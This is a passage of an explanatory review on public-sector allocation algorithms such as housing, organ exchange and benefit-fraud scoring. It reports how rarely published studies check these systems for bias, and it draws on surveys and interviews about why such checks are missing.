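# Bias audits of public-sector allocation algorithms: why published studies rarely check for discrimination and what checks exist

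## How public bodies allocate scarce help by algorithm, and what counts as a check for discrimination

Public bodies often cannot help everyone who qualifies. Housing agencies, transplant services, hospitals and welfare departments have to decide who comes first, and many use an allocation algorithm, which is a rule or statistical model that ranks, selects or schedules people for something limited. The number of places, organs, payments or appointments available is the system's capacity. In *Local Justice and the Algorithmic Allocation of Scarce Societal Resources*, Das (2022) defines the field as the allocation of resources that are scarce and that society controls or regulates. In most such cases governments have also decided against selling to the highest bidder, although Iran has a market for kidneys.

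Critics have long warned that allocation algorithms may discriminate, but the people who design them seldom test for it. Esnaashari, Bright and colleagues (2023), in *Approaches to the Algorithmic Allocation of Public Resources*, reviewed 75 studies that proposed an allocation algorithm and found that three included a check for bias. The form of such a check depends on how the algorithm works and what it allocates.

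### Ranking people, or solving for everyone at once

Scoring is the simpler design. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, uses it to allocate longer-term housing for homeless people. About 800 units became available in 2019, while more than 2,000 eligible households were assessed, according to the county Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Housing Assessment (AHA) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2026). The county's model uses administrative records to estimate how likely a person is to have each of four outcomes if left unhoused for the next year: a mental health inpatient stay, a jail booking, four or more emergency room visits, or another spell of homelessness. It combines the four estimates into one score from 1 to 10. A vacancy goes to whoever has the highest score on the waiting list, though a staff member makes the final referral and other staff can argue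 for someone whose score looks wrong.

No particular score guarantees a home, because the cutoff depends on how many homes are available. *When predictions are used to allocate scarce health care resources* (Kent, Paulus and colleagues, 2020) makes the same point about ventilators in the Covid-19 pandemic. Capacity sets the cutoff when resources are scarce, so the order of the list matters rather than each person's exact risk.

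Some patients who need a kidney have a willing donor whose blood group or tissue type is incompatible with theirs. NHS Blood and Transplant's *UK Living Kidney Sharing Scheme* describes how two or three such pairs can swap donors in a cycle, or how a stranger's donation can start a chain in which each patient's own donor gives to the next patient. Four times a year, the service pools everyone registered and runs an optimiser, a program that searches for the best combination of exchanges.

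NHS Blood and Transplant's *Living Donor Kidney Transplantation* (2026) defines the best combination of exchanges by five criteria, applied in strict order. The optimiser first finds as many two-way exchanges as possible, counting three-way exchanges that contain a two-way one. It then maximises the total number of transplants, next minimises three-way exchanges, and fourth favours three-way exchanges that contain a two-way one. The last criterion is points for individual patients: 50 for each earlier matching run they were in, up to 50 for being hard to match, and smaller amounts for tissue match and the donors' ages. A patient who has waited through four runs has 200 points for waiting, but these count only between combinations that tie on the first four criteria. The University of Glasgow's *Algorithms for paired kidney donation* credits its newer algorithms with 316 additional transplants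 since August 2013, 44% more than the earlier ones would have identified.

One agency can use both designs. NHS Blood and Transplant ranks eligible patients afresh for each organ from a deceased donor and offers the organ to them in that order. The whole-assignment approach is more common in the research literature. At least 60% of the studies that Esnaashari and colleagues reviewed used it, often to schedule hospital patients in a way that reduces waiting.

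How an analyst can check for discrimination depends on whether the algorithm ranks people or optimises an average. A ranking gives each person a score, so an analyst can compare scores across groups. An optimiser that minimises average waiting time may produce no scores to compare and no predictions to test against past records. It can still treat groups unevenly. For example, if short appointments are easier to fit into a timetable and older patients tend to need long ones, the timetable with the shortest average wait may make older patients wait longer, even though the optimiser doesn't use age.

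### Burdens as well as goods

Algorithms also allocate burdens. Das, following the political theorist Jon Elster, discusses "necessary burdens" alongside scarce resources, and names draft boards among the institutions that have had to allocate them. A current example is the review of benefit claims for fraud. New claimants of Universal Credit, the UK's main working-age benefit, can ask for an advance on their first payment. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) paid 1.4 million advances in 2024–25, worth £0.8 billion, according to its *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025). A machine-learning model scores requests for fraud risk and refers the high-risk ones to staff, who decide whether to pay. Genuine claimants whom staff then approve wait a median of one extra day, while those wrongly refused suffer greater harm.

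A higher selection rate (the share of a group that the system selects) helps a group when the system allocates flats and hurts it when the system allocates fraud reviews. The effect is less clear in some cases, such as child welfare, where extra attention from an agency may be support for one family and surveillance for another.

### Who ought to come first

Even with perfect information, somebody has to choose a principle of priority. Das takes three from Elster that turn on a person's welfare:

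- **The worst off now.** Most US homelessness services work roughly this way, and so does much transplantation from deceased donors, where the sickest patients come first.
- **The best outcome after help.** A selective public school may admit the pupils who will end up most accomplished, even if the school itself adds little.
- **The greatest gain from help.** Battlefield triage passes over those who will recover anyway and those beyond saving, and treats the people in between.

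Institutions also use queues, lotteries, quotas and plain influence. Das does not claim that any one principle is right everywhere. For instance, giving transplants to less sick patients earlier might produce better results overall, but societies dislike feeling that the sickest could be abandoned.

Real systems mix these principles. Allegheny's score measures how badly a person would fare without housing, which seems to follow the first principle. But when the county updated the model in 2025, it gave the risk of future homelessness half the weight in the score. It justified this by expected gain, reasoning that housing programmes do prevent homelessness and that high scorers would then be the people most likely to benefit. Gain is hard to predict, as Kent and colleagues explain, because ordinary records do not show how the same patient would have done both with and without treatment. Agencies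 therefore use risk as a substitute.

The choice of rationing principle shifts help between groups even when the model makes no mistakes. If hospitals ration by years of life saved, the young come before the old and, with Covid-19, presumably women before men. In Allegheny County, an updated housing score shifted priority towards men. *Allegheny Housing Assessment* (2026), the county Department of Human Services' methodology report on the update, puts the one-year risk of homelessness at 38% for men and 26% for women. Under the new score, women's share of the single people in the top band fell from 30% to 23%. The county concluded that the update "does not substantially shift the allocation of resources", which fits its figures for race much better than its figures for sex.

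### Disparity, bias and discrimination

That fall is a disparity, meaning a measured difference between groups in selection, error or benefit, whether or not anything justifies it. To call a disparity discrimination is to judge that it reflects unjustified worse treatment, or an unjustified worse effect, tied to membership of a group. The use of "bias" varies more. In *What about fairness, bias and discrimination?*, the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), uses "bias" for a leaning in how a person, institution or system reaches decisions, and "discrimination" for the adverse effects that result. Plenty of research, however, calls any group difference bias.

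A disparity can arise without any prejudice in the model. Moon and Guha (2026), in *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms*, consider a city that houses homeless families before single adults and treats everyone within each category alike. Refugees in their data are more often in families, so they get housing at a higher rate even though the rule doesn't mention refugees.

Britain's Equality Act 2010 forbids discrimination on the basis of nine protected characteristics: race, sex, age, disability, sexual orientation, religion or belief, gender reassignment, pregnancy or maternity, and being married or in a civil partnership. Direct discrimination is treating someone less favourably because of one of these characteristics. Indirect discrimination comes from a rule that applies to everyone but puts one group at a disadvantage without sufficient justification. In *ICO explores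 bias and discrimination in AI* (2019), the law firm HSF Kramer illustrates both with a bank that may have refused loans to women because they were women, or to people in certain occupations that more women than men hold.

Measuring a disparity raises the question of whether it is justified but cannot settle it. In the ICO's lending example, a system that gives women lower credit scores appears discriminatory, but it may be lawful if the bank can show that using it is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. Under the same test, the questions for Allegheny's housing score would be whether preventing homelessness justifies a ranking that favours men, and whether another ranking would do nearly as well with less effect on women.

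Deleting the protected characteristic from the data does not rule out discrimination, because other variables can stand in for it. The ICO notes that where more women work part-time, a model that uses working hours may end up sorting people by sex. Lists of inputs can also be unclear. According to Allegheny's public FAQ, the model uses age and gender "but not race", yet the methodology report from the same month lists race and ethnicity among the candidate features. Whether or not the model uses race, only a comparison of results would show how the score treats Black and white applicants.

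### Kinds of error

An allocation system produces a false positive when it selects someone it should not have, and a false negative when it fails to select someone it should have. In fraud control, a false positive is an honest claimant placed under review, and a false negative is a fraud that goes undetected. In housing, a false negative is a person left in a shelter who needed the flat. A false positive is a person who received a home but would have coped without one, and because capacity is fixed, someone in greater need goes without that home. Where need exceeds capacity, even a flawless ranking leaves some people in need unserved, because of the housing supply rather than the model.

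To compare errors between groups, an auditor has to know each group's need rate, the share of its members who truly qualify for or need the good. If the need rate is higher among men than among women, selecting the same share of each will reach a smaller share of the men in need than of the women in need. An auditor may therefore compare coverage, the share of a group's people in need whom the system selects, or precision, the share of a group's selected people who were correctly selected. These comparisons can lead to different conclusions.

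All of these checks assume that the true outcome has been recorded. A model learns to predict its target variable, a recorded quantity that may be a poor measure of need. Allegheny can observe hospital use only for people on Medicaid, the US public health insurance for people with low incomes, and it trained the parts of its model that predict hospital use on them alone. People who need a hospital but don't go will look like a lower risk. DWP counts a referral as correct if a member of staff refused the payment, so refusals caused by staff prejudice would also count as correct. The department tries to limit this by mixing a control group in with the high-risk cases and not telling staff that the model referred a claim.

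### What a bias check is, and who can run one

A bias check is any test of whether a system's outputs, errors or effects differ between groups. A bias audit examines one system in a structured way, includes such checks, and reports the results. Several other exercises resemble bias checks and audits but have a different purpose.

The most common check is an accuracy test. Allegheny reports that its updated score reaches 0.72 for jail bookings on a standard measure, the chance that the model ranks a person who was later booked above one who was not (0.5 would be a coin toss). That figure pools everyone, so a model could rank men well and women badly and still have a respectable average. Better accuracy may even widen a gap between groups. Moon, Tamura and Guha (2026) argue in *The Accuracy Trap* that when places are very scarce, a noisy ranking lets some members of the lower-scoring group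 through by luck, and a more accurate ranking reduces that luck. They added random noise to risk scores for Toronto child welfare cases and US breast cancer patients, and the relative gap between groups shrank as the noise grew. Real models do not err at random, so this is weaker evidence about what happens when an agency replaces a poor model with a good one, but it is enough to show that an accuracy figure cannot also serve as a bias check.

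An ethics statement gives reasons for a system's goal. About a third of the studies that Esnaashari and colleagues reviewed gave some ethical reasons for whom they prioritized. The review rightly counted this separately from bias, because a good case for serving the sickest patients first is not evidence that the system identifies them equally well in every ethnic group.

Impact assessments are broader than bias audits and often come earlier. *Examining the Black Box* (2020), by the Ada Lovelace Institute and DataKind UK, distinguishes bias audits from three other kinds of assessment: an agency's risk assessment before a system goes live, a later evaluation of its effects on people, and a regulator's inspection for legal compliance. A bias audit tests one specific hypothesis by comparing a system's inputs with its outputs. The other three may include a bias check, but need not. For example,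 the impact assessments in the official record of the UK's organ-offering system, NHS Blood and Transplant's *Organ Offering Scheme Algorithms*, are all data protection assessments. Periodic reviews of the scheme check for disadvantaged patient groups instead. Bias audits can be too narrow, since one that finds no bias by sex does not show whether the system is biased by race, disability or any other characteristic.

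Researchers, the agency using the algorithm, and outsiders can all check for discrimination. Researchers who publish a study have the model and the data, and can test before anyone's housing depends on it. The agency sees live decisions and their outcomes, but it is assessing its own work. Outsiders are more independent but usually struggle to get access. Allegheny County has used both external and internal checks. The auditing organisation Eticas reviewed the original tool and found that it performed better than the earlier questionnaire for all protected groups, though this doesn't mean it performed equally well for each. The county's own staff ran the comparison for the 2025 update, and one of the two academics who reviewed that update had led the development of the original tool.

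How well outsiders can check DWP's fraud model for bias depends on the access they get. The Public Law Project, a legal charity, obtained an internal fairness analysis only through a freedom of information request, as reported in Computer Weekly's *DWP 'fairness analysis' reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*. The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), a watchdog for the rights of EU citizens in the UK, had more access. After a site visit and classified briefings, it was satisfied that nationality "is not a risk factor in the model", but it could not publish the evidence (IMA, 2026). DWP's published figures show that the model referred non-UK nationals more often than UK nationals. The two findings are compatible because a model can produce different referral rates by nationality without using nationality as an input.

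## Literature reviews that count how many studies check for bias

Only three of the 75 studies that Esnaashari and colleagues reviewed included a bias check, even though researchers who publish an allocation algorithm are better placed than outsiders to run one. This appears to be the only such count that covers several public services, and its sample is small, so it matters how the team counted and whether counts in other fields agree.

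### How Esnaashari and colleagues counted

The team searched Scopus, a database of academic publications, for papers from 2020 to 2023. A paper had to match three sets of terms: "resource allocation" or "prioritization"; an algorithmic term such as "machine learning" or "decision support system"; and a field of use, such as patient scheduling, triage, disaster, organ transplantation, food, homelessness or welfare. The search returned 1,070 papers.

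Six researchers used 15 randomly chosen papers to agree on what was relevant, then divided the 1,070 papers among themselves and sorted them by title and abstract. That left 176 papers that applied an algorithm to an allocation problem. The team also set aside 30 literature reviews and 43 papers that offered guidelines. After reading the 176 in full, they kept 75.

For each of the 75 papers, the team recorded the field, the goal, the technique and several features of responsible design. The question on bias was whether the authors had detected or mitigated it. This is a low bar, since a single comparison of waiting times between men and women would presumably pass. The literal wording could exclude a paper that tested for bias and found none, but the team describes its result as the number of papers that "had checked their system for bias". Only three papers (4%) had done so. The team's discussion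 of bias doesn't name them, so readers can't tell how thorough the checks were or which groups they compared.

Authors paid more attention to other aspects of responsible design. About a third (32%) justified their choice of goal by giving an argument, consulting experts or citing guidelines for their field. Another 22% built in some flexibility, for example by letting policymakers adjust the balance between fairness and efficiency, and about 20% considered whether people could understand the system's decisions.

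Many papers also reported how much better their system performed than current practice. On average, waiting times improved by 49%, resource use by 46%, and survival or a similar measure of success by 20%. A hospital should not expect gains this large, because the averages cover only papers that gave both old and new values, and researchers whose system made waits longer would have had little reason to publish. Still, these authors had outcomes to compare, so where their data included age, sex or ethnicity, they could have done a basic bias check just by breaking down the same waiting times by group.

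### How far to trust the 4%

Three cases are too few for a precise estimate. If the 75 papers were a random sample of a larger literature, the 95% confidence interval for the true share would run from about 1% to 11%. (This and the later intervals use Wilson's method, a standard formula that works well for small counts.) Even at 11%, nearly three times the reported rate, about nine in ten papers would lack a check.

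The interval accounts for chance but not for errors in reading the papers. Esnaashari and colleagues do not report how often two readers agreed on whether a paper checked for bias, and readers can easily overlook a check in an appendix or under a heading such as "subgroup analysis". If they missed three such papers, the share that checked for bias would double to 8%.

A bigger limitation is that 71% of the sample is about healthcare, and the largest group of those papers is about scheduling patients or operating rooms. Disaster response makes up 14% and organ transplantation 9%, which leaves four or five papers for homelessness and welfare together. The 4% figure therefore mostly reflects hospital research. It also has little bearing on algorithms that select people or places for scrutiny, because the search terms did not include fraud, policing or inspections.

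At least 60% of the papers in the sample used optimisation. A bias check is relevant to these papers too, because an optimiser can treat groups unevenly, and the waiting times it produces would show this. If they were excluded on the grounds that a check makes less sense for them, and all three checks came from the 30 or so remaining papers, the rate among those would be about 10%.

The team also excluded papers that predict something about people to help an agency prioritise them, but do not allocate anything directly. Much of the research on bias is about this kind of prediction. *Critical appraisal of fairness metrics for artificial intelligence-based clinical prediction models* (2026), a review of literature from 2014 to 2024, found 63 fairness metrics in 42 studies. These metrics measure whether a model discriminates against a person or group. Esnaashari and colleagues may therefore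 have screened out the papers most likely to include a check. Whether they did depends on how common checks are in ordinary prediction papers, which several other teams have counted.

All of these counts measure what authors report. Researchers might run a check, find nothing and leave it out of the paper. Work done inside government may not reach an academic database. For example, a Scopus search would probably not find Allegheny County's own comparisons of its housing score across groups. The 4% is a share of published studies, and the share of systems in use that somebody has tested could be higher or lower.

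### Homelessness, child welfare and operations research

No later review appears to have repeated the count across the same range of services. The closest in subject is *A Human-Centered Review of Algorithms in Homelessness Research* (Moon and Guha, 2024), which covers 57 papers from 1998 to 2023, nearly all from the United States and Canada. Nine of them (16%) examined fairness or bias.

That is four times Esnaashari and colleagues' share, but the two figures measure different things. Moon and Guha describe the nine as papers that question fairness, justice and bias from a human-centred perspective, which is broader than comparing a model's results between groups. Also, only 15 of the 58 algorithms in the review (one paper had two) allocated resources, while 31 predicted a person's risk of homelessness or related harm.

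The review also gives some idea of which developers could have checked for bias. All 31 risk models used individual demographics, such as age or gender, as inputs, so their developers had at least some group data. Yet even if all nine papers on fairness were about risk models, more than two-thirds of the risk models were not checked. Only six of the 15 allocation models used individual demographics. Eleven of the 58 algorithms used results from existing risk questionnaires. The creators of one widely used questionnaire, the VI-SPDAT, have since announced that they are phasing it out, partly because of concerns about racial bias. An algorithm that relies on its scores could reproduce any such bias.

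Child welfare agencies use algorithms to help decide which reports of abuse to investigate. *A Systematic Review of Sophisticated Predictive and Prescriptive Analytics in Child Welfare* (Hall, Sage and colleagues, 2023) found 15 studies from January 2010 to March 2020 that predicted outcomes such as confirmed maltreatment and recommended how to respond. Six considered ethics, equity or bias when designing or implementing the model, for instance by leaving out race. Three evaluated the model on those grounds.

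One of those three studies did not check for bias. It argued that its model would reduce unfounded referrals, which is a claim about accuracy, though Hall and colleagues counted it as an evaluation of ethics. The other two compared racial groups. In one, a New Zealand team found that its model flagged Māori children out of proportion to their share of confirmed cases, and building a separate model for Māori children did not fix this. Two of the 15 studies (13%) therefore checked for bias, but with so few studies the interval runs from 4% to 38%.

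Operations research, which uses simulation and optimisation to run complex systems, is the field closest to the scheduling papers in Esnaashari and colleagues' sample. *Operations research in global health* (Bradley, Jung and colleagues, 2017) surveyed 1,099 studies and explored health equity through a subset of 44. That subset also happens to be 4% of the total, but it was used to illustrate a theme, so the figure isn't a rate of bias checks. A study can aim to bring clinics to poor regions without testing whether its own model treats groups evenly.

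Esnaashari and colleagues' sample has too few papers on disaster relief or poverty targeting to estimate how often studies in either field check for bias. It includes ten or eleven disaster papers, and one of the two welfare papers they describe is about using mobile phone data to choose recipients of cash transfers in Togo.

### Counts in health research

Health researchers have produced the most counts, mostly of prediction models. In *Machine Learning and Public Health*, Altamirano, Vreeken and Ghebreab (2025) reviewed 35 studies with Dutch data or authors, published between January 2021 and February 2025. They included only studies that trained a machine-learning model on a public health problem, such as the spread of an infectious disease or the mental health of a population. They excluded hospital operations, so their sample has little in common with Esnaashari and colleagues'.

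Two reviewers scored each study using the Risk of Algorithmic Bias Assessment Tool (RABAT), which the review team developed from two established instruments for judging bias in medical research and a Microsoft checklist for responsible AI. Its ten questions include whether a paper discusses bias in its data, identifies groups at risk and reports sensitive attributes such as ethnicity. The reviewers scored each answer from 0 (absent) to 3 (extensive) and agreed on 71% to 89% of the papers, depending on the question.

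The studies scored well on standard scientific reporting but poorly on fairness. The average score was 1.64 for describing samples and missing data, and 0.06 for discussing fairness. Thirty-one of the 35 studies did not mention fairness. None used a fairness metric or reported the model's errors separately for different groups.

RABAT also converts the average scores into risk levels, but these are less reliable than the finding that 35 papers made no comparison by group. The team adjusted the cut-offs to fit the spread of scores it had observed, and one question, on data bias, was rated "high risk" with an average of 0.74, just under the cut-off of 0.75. The tool also measures only what a paper reports, so a study with a low score may still have a model that treats groups evenly.

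Another count of zero is less clear-cut. Rountree, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reporting of Fairness Metrics in Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, looked at 45 highly cited papers, 23 on cardiovascular disease and 22 on Covid-19, and found that none used a fairness metric, meaning a formal measure such as whether a model has the same true positive rate in each group. But they also found that comparing a model's performance by sex or race was "somewhat common". Such comparisons are bias checks too, so some of the papers did check for bias, though Rountree and colleagues don't say how many. At most 24 of the 45 could have checked for racial bias, because only 24 had data on race or ethnicity.

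Palliative care, for people with life-limiting illnesses, is closer to allocation because some of its models determine which patients a specialist team will see. *Machine Learning in Palliative Care* (Zaidi, Dolatabadi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 121 studies from 2015 to 2026. A study received full credit for equity if it reported its model's performance by group, took steps to reduce bias or used a formal equity measure. Eight studies (7%) received full credit, eight received partial credit, and 105 did not address equity.

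The distinction between full and partial credit is not entirely consistent. Two of the studies given partial credit reported accuracy by group, one by age and the other by age, sex, income and type of cancer, but did not discuss fairness. Counting these two as having checked for bias brings the total to ten studies, or 8%.

Zaidi and colleagues also sorted the studies by how far the model had progressed. Combining the two lists shows that all eight studies with full credit were among the 41 that had tested their model on outside data or tried it in a clinical setting. None of the 80 studies that had tested a model only on data from its own development earned full credit. Checks may therefore be rarest in early proposals, and many published allocation algorithms are at that stage. In homelessness research, for example, Moon and Guha found that many of the allocation models were simulations.

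In health, the share of studies that check for bias is highest for products already on the market. Walston, Takita and colleagues (2026), in *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI*, collected 545 studies that tested commercial radiology software on patients. Of these, 83 (15%) reported results by sex, age or race, but only nine (fewer than 2%) reported them by race or ethnicity.

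Walston and colleagues also calculate how poorly a product could perform for one group despite a good overall result. One chest X-ray product detected 84% of cases on average, in studies where 47% of the patients were women. If all the missed cases were women, it would have detected only 66% of cases among them. In a group that makes up 14% of patients, as Asian patients do in a typical dataset, it could have detected no cases at all and still had the same overall result. Nobody suggests that the product performs this badly, but readers cannot rule out these worst cases without results by group.

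| Review | What the team looked for | Studies with it | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Esnaashari and colleagues, allocation | Bias detected or mitigated | 3 of 75 | 4% | 1–11% |
| Moon and Guha, homelessness | Any examination of fairness or bias | 9 of 57 | 16% | 9–27% |
| Hall and colleagues, child welfare | Comparison of racial groups | 2 of 15 | 13% | 4–38% |
| Altamirano and colleagues, Dutch public health | Fairness metrics or errors by group | 0 of 35 | 0% | 0–10% |
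| Rountree and colleagues, heart disease and Covid-19 | Formal fairness metrics only | 0 of 45 | 0% | 0–8% |
| Zaidi and colleagues, palliative care | Performance by group, bias reduction or equity measures | 8 of 121 | 7% | 3–13% |
| Walston and colleagues, radiology products | Performance by sex, age or race | 83 of 545 | 15% | 12–18% |

The definitions differ too much for an average across the table to be meaningful. Broader definitions tend to give higher shares, but none exceeds 16%. Several teams excluded kinds of study that others included, so the shares probably aren't all low just because the teams counted the same papers. Including the prediction papers that Esnaashari and colleagues left out would probably not have changed their result much, since checks are uncommon in that literature too.

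Some reviews report much higher percentages that don't belong in this comparison. *Operationalizing fair AI in healthcare* (2026) found that 26% of its 66 studies deal with audits, but it included only studies about making AI in healthcare fair. The figure therefore measures how often fairness researchers write about audits, not how many developers of medical AI audit their models.

### Whether checks are becoming more common

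It is unclear whether newer studies check for bias more often, despite years of high public concern about biased algorithms. The largest dataset on this question is from radiology. Walston and colleagues estimated that the odds of a study reporting results by group rose by about 4% with each publication year (odds ratio 1.039, 95% interval 0.959 to 1.127). Over ten years, that interval covers everything from a one-third drop in the odds to more than a tripling, so the data show no clear rise but do not rule out a substantial one. The estimated trend in reporting results by race was slightly downward, which could also be chance.

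Altamirano and colleagues ran their search twice, partly to see whether practice had improved. The first search, in December 2023, found 21 studies, and the second, in February 2025, found 14. None of the studies included a fairness metric. However, finding none among only 14 studies in the second search is compatible with a true rate of about 20%.

The strongest evidence that checks have become more common comes from palliative care. All eight studies with full credit date from 2022 to 2025. That is eight of the 84 studies published since 2021 (10%) and none of the 37 published earlier. If checks were equally likely in both periods, all eight would fall in the later one about 5% of the time. The evidence is weaker if we also count the two studies that reported accuracy by group without discussing fairness, because one of them dates from 2015. The split is then nine of 84 against one of 37,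 and a difference at least that favourable to the later period would occur by chance about one time in eight.

In a related comparison, Rountree and colleagues expected Covid-19 researchers to use fairness metrics more often than cardiovascular researchers, whose long-running studies often began before such metrics existed. Neither group used them, so the newer field did no better, at least among its most cited papers.

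For allocation algorithms, the reviews don't show a trend over time. Esnaashari and colleagues give a single share for 2020 to 2023, and Moon and Guha give one for a 26-year period. Someone would have to repeat the Scopus search for later years to find out whether the 4% has changed.

### What counts of prediction studies can say about allocation

Most of the later evidence comes from clinical prediction, so its relevance to allocation depends on how similar the two kinds of research are. They overlap because an agency can use a risk model to rank people for help, as Allegheny County does. Moon and Guha found that developers of homelessness risk models often had this use in mind, even though their models did not account for which services were available. When a model is used this way, comparing its errors between groups is directly relevant to who gets help.

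However, such a comparison covers only part of the system. In their later paper on prioritization, Moon and Guha show that under one common kind of priority rule, the ratio between two groups' chances of getting help can grow without limit as places become scarcer. Better predictions would not necessarily remove this disparity. A developer could therefore find that a prediction model has equal error rates and still know little about how the places are divided.

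Prediction and allocation researchers may also have different habits. Prediction researchers have ready-made tools for comparing groups, though the review that lists 63 fairness metrics found only 19 designed for healthcare. Someone who builds a hospital timetable has fewer standard measures. But allocation researchers have to decide who should come first, which might lead them to think about groups sooner. Some of the homelessness papers, for instance, compare the results of favouring the most vulnerable people with the results of favouring those most likely to benefit.

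Allocation studies should include checks even less often than prediction studies if a lack of suitable measures is a large part of the problem, but more often if thinking about priorities encourages checks. Esnaashari and colleagues' 4% fits the first expectation slightly better, but its interval overlaps with those of most of the clinical counts. The clinical evidence makes it unlikely that checks are routine in allocation research, but it is too indirect to narrow the range of 1% to 11%.

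## Surveys and interviews on why the checks are rare

Published studies seldom check for bias, even though people have argued in public about biased algorithms for a decade. In May 2016 the US news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS, software that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend, wrongly labelled Black defendants as high risk more often than white ones. The company that sold COMPAS disputed ProPublica's method. Virginia Eubanks's book *Automating Inequality* (2018) extended the debate to welfare, housing and child protection. In the Netherlands, a court ruled in 2020 that the law behind SyRI, a system for detecting benefit and tax fraud, breached the European Convention on Human Rights. The Dutch tax authority had also wrongly accused thousands of families of childcare benefit fraud and made them repay the money, a scandal that led the government to resign in January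 2021.

Esnaashari and colleagues remarked in 2023 that this discussion had yet to reach most of the research on allocation. Their count of papers can't show why, because researchers who leave out a bias check rarely give a reason. The best evidence on reasons comes from one survey and several interview studies with people who build or run such systems.

### What Dutch public health researchers say they do

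*From Awareness to Action* (Altamirano, Portegies and Ghebreab, 2026) reports a survey of 73 people in the Netherlands who use machine learning in public health. Two of the three researchers had also worked on the earlier review of 35 Dutch studies. The survey ran from February to August 2025, so it covers work that had not yet reached a journal. Of the respondents, 53% were academics, and the rest were mostly public health professionals, engineers and policymakers. Respondents worked mainly at universities, hospitals and government bodies.

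Respondents could choose more than one way in which they assess bias:

| Way of assessing bias | Respondents | Share of 73 |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity analysis (testing how far results change, for example between subgroups) | 49 | 67% |
| Demographic analysis | 39 | 53% |
| Informal discussion | 38 | 52% |
| Formal fairness metrics | 10 | 14% |
| External review | 8 | 11% |
| None | 9 | 12% |

By their own answers, more than half of these researchers do something close to a bias check, yet no paper in the earlier review compared errors between groups. Some researchers may run a comparison and leave it out of the paper. Others may have ticked "demographic" because they put age and sex into a model or described the make-up of their sample, neither of which shows how the model treats each group.

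Few respondents did much about bias. Asked how far they had mitigated it, 45% answered "not at all" and 27% "minimal". For monitoring fairness over time, the figures were 56% and 25%. (Altamirano and colleagues write that 11% did moderate or stronger monitoring, but the answers they tabulate add up to 19%.)

Yet 65 of the 72 respondents who answered said they would accept some loss of accuracy for fairness: 45 a small loss, 16 a moderate one and four a significant one. It is easy to agree to this in a questionnaire. The answers also explain little about why checks are missing, because comparing errors between groups doesn't affect accuracy unless someone changes the model in response.

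Altamirano and colleagues describe their figures as patterns in an exploratory sample, not estimates for all Dutch researchers. No complete list of such researchers exists to sample from. The team sent 105 personal invitations and recruited through social media and events, so the response rate is unknown. People who care about fairness were probably more likely to answer, and respondents may have overstated their good habits. Both would make checks look more common than they are, so the true share using fairness metrics is probably below 14%.

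The survey also had no question about why people skip checks. Its answers on training, definitions and sources of knowledge offer some clues, but the interview studies cover obstacles more directly. Interviews can show that an obstacle exists but not how common it is. Most of the interviewees worked in agencies or companies, whereas many published allocation models come from academics, so some explanations are well supported for systems in use but much less so for published proposals. The explanations below are ordered roughly from best to least supported.

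### Nobody has the job of checking

For *Analysing and Organising Human Communications for AI Fairness-Related Decisions* (2024), Dankloff, Skoric and colleagues interviewed 11 developers, managers and advisers who had worked on Dutch public-sector algorithms, ten of them in social security. They asked in each interview who did what at every stage of a project, then coded the transcripts by role, task and problem.

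Developers made most of the decisions, including decisions about bias that nobody had clearly assigned to them. Managers tended to defer to them. One manager said that on error rates and bias they "rely on the technical teams' judgment". Another, who had a technical background, said bias analysis was sometimes so complex that "even as an expert I sometimes don't understand it". Developers lacked guidance from people who knew the policy area, and the people the systems affected were almost never involved.

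Responsibility was weakest once a system was in use. One developer told the team that "we don't monitor what the municipalities are doing with the results". The coders found 90 mentions of the evaluation stage in the interviews and 10 of monitoring. These counts are rough, since they depend on who was interviewed and what the interviewers asked, but they fit the low rate of monitoring in the survey.

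Predictive models can go wrong when nobody connects the people who collect data with the people who model it. Veale, Van Kleek and Binns (2018), in *Fairness and Accountability Design Needs for Algorithmic Support*, spoke to a police modeller who was trying to predict where human trafficking takes place. After a tip-off, officers had investigated car washes and found cases there. Few other cases were on record, so the model learned to predict trafficking at car washes. The modeller found this kind of feedback loop hard to explain to senior staff. The same mechanism could make an ethnic group appear riskier if officers look harder at that group.

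Agencies can have even less room to check systems they buy from companies. Kawakami, Coston and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Up Public Sector AI*, interviewed 16 people at three US public agencies, including directors, analysts and frontline staff. Some were frustrated that they could not investigate ethical questions about tools they had bought, because their contracts gave vendors little reason to disclose how they had built and evaluated the tools. An agency may assume that the vendor has tested for bias, while the vendor may consider the effects on residents to be the agency's responsibility.

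Private companies with fairness specialists have a similar problem. For *What We Can't Measure, We Can't Understand*, Andrus, Spitzer and colleagues (2021) interviewed 38 people at 26 organisations, most of them for-profit technology companies. Interviewees often said that fairness teams had no clear way to get their recommendations adopted, because other teams already had settled routines for using data.

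This explanation has the broadest support, since three teams found that responsibility was unclear or ineffective in different countries and kinds of organisation. Applying it to published research is an inference. If no author, reviewer or editor of a journal paper insists on a comparison by group, leaving it out has no consequences. That would fit the low counts, but none of these studies included researchers who write allocation papers.

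### Data on ethnicity are hard to get

Almost everyone Andrus and colleagues interviewed said that limited access to demographic data was a significant barrier. Nearly all the companies that collected their own data had data on gender and age, and often used it to look for bias. But outside employment, healthcare and parts of finance, few interviewees had data on race, so most did not test for racial bias.

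Data protection law is part of the reason. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives extra protection to "special category" data, which includes race but not age or gender. Few interviewees thought the law ruled out collecting such data, and guidance from the ICO, the UK regulator, says that organisations can use it to detect bias. But company lawyers tended to choose the safest course and collect nothing. Interviewees also worried that customers would distrust a company that suddenly asked for their race.

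In the US, mortgage lenders must collect demographic data, while providers of other credit are nearly barred from doing so, although anti-discrimination law applies to both. Some lenders guess a borrower's race from surname and address, as the federal consumer finance regulator also does. Their compliance staff then test finished models and send back any that fail, often without letting the engineers see the data.

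Public-sector modellers who are cautious about sensitive data often keep it out of the model. In late 2016, Veale and colleagues interviewed 27 people who worked on government machine learning in five countries, not including the United States. Their projects covered areas such as tax, policing, justice and child protection. None of the projects used a characteristic that the law forbade, and many interviewees saw the choice of inputs as the main or only way to prevent discrimination. A lead modeller at one tax agency kept an informal list of variables to avoid, which included age and location even though the law allowed both.

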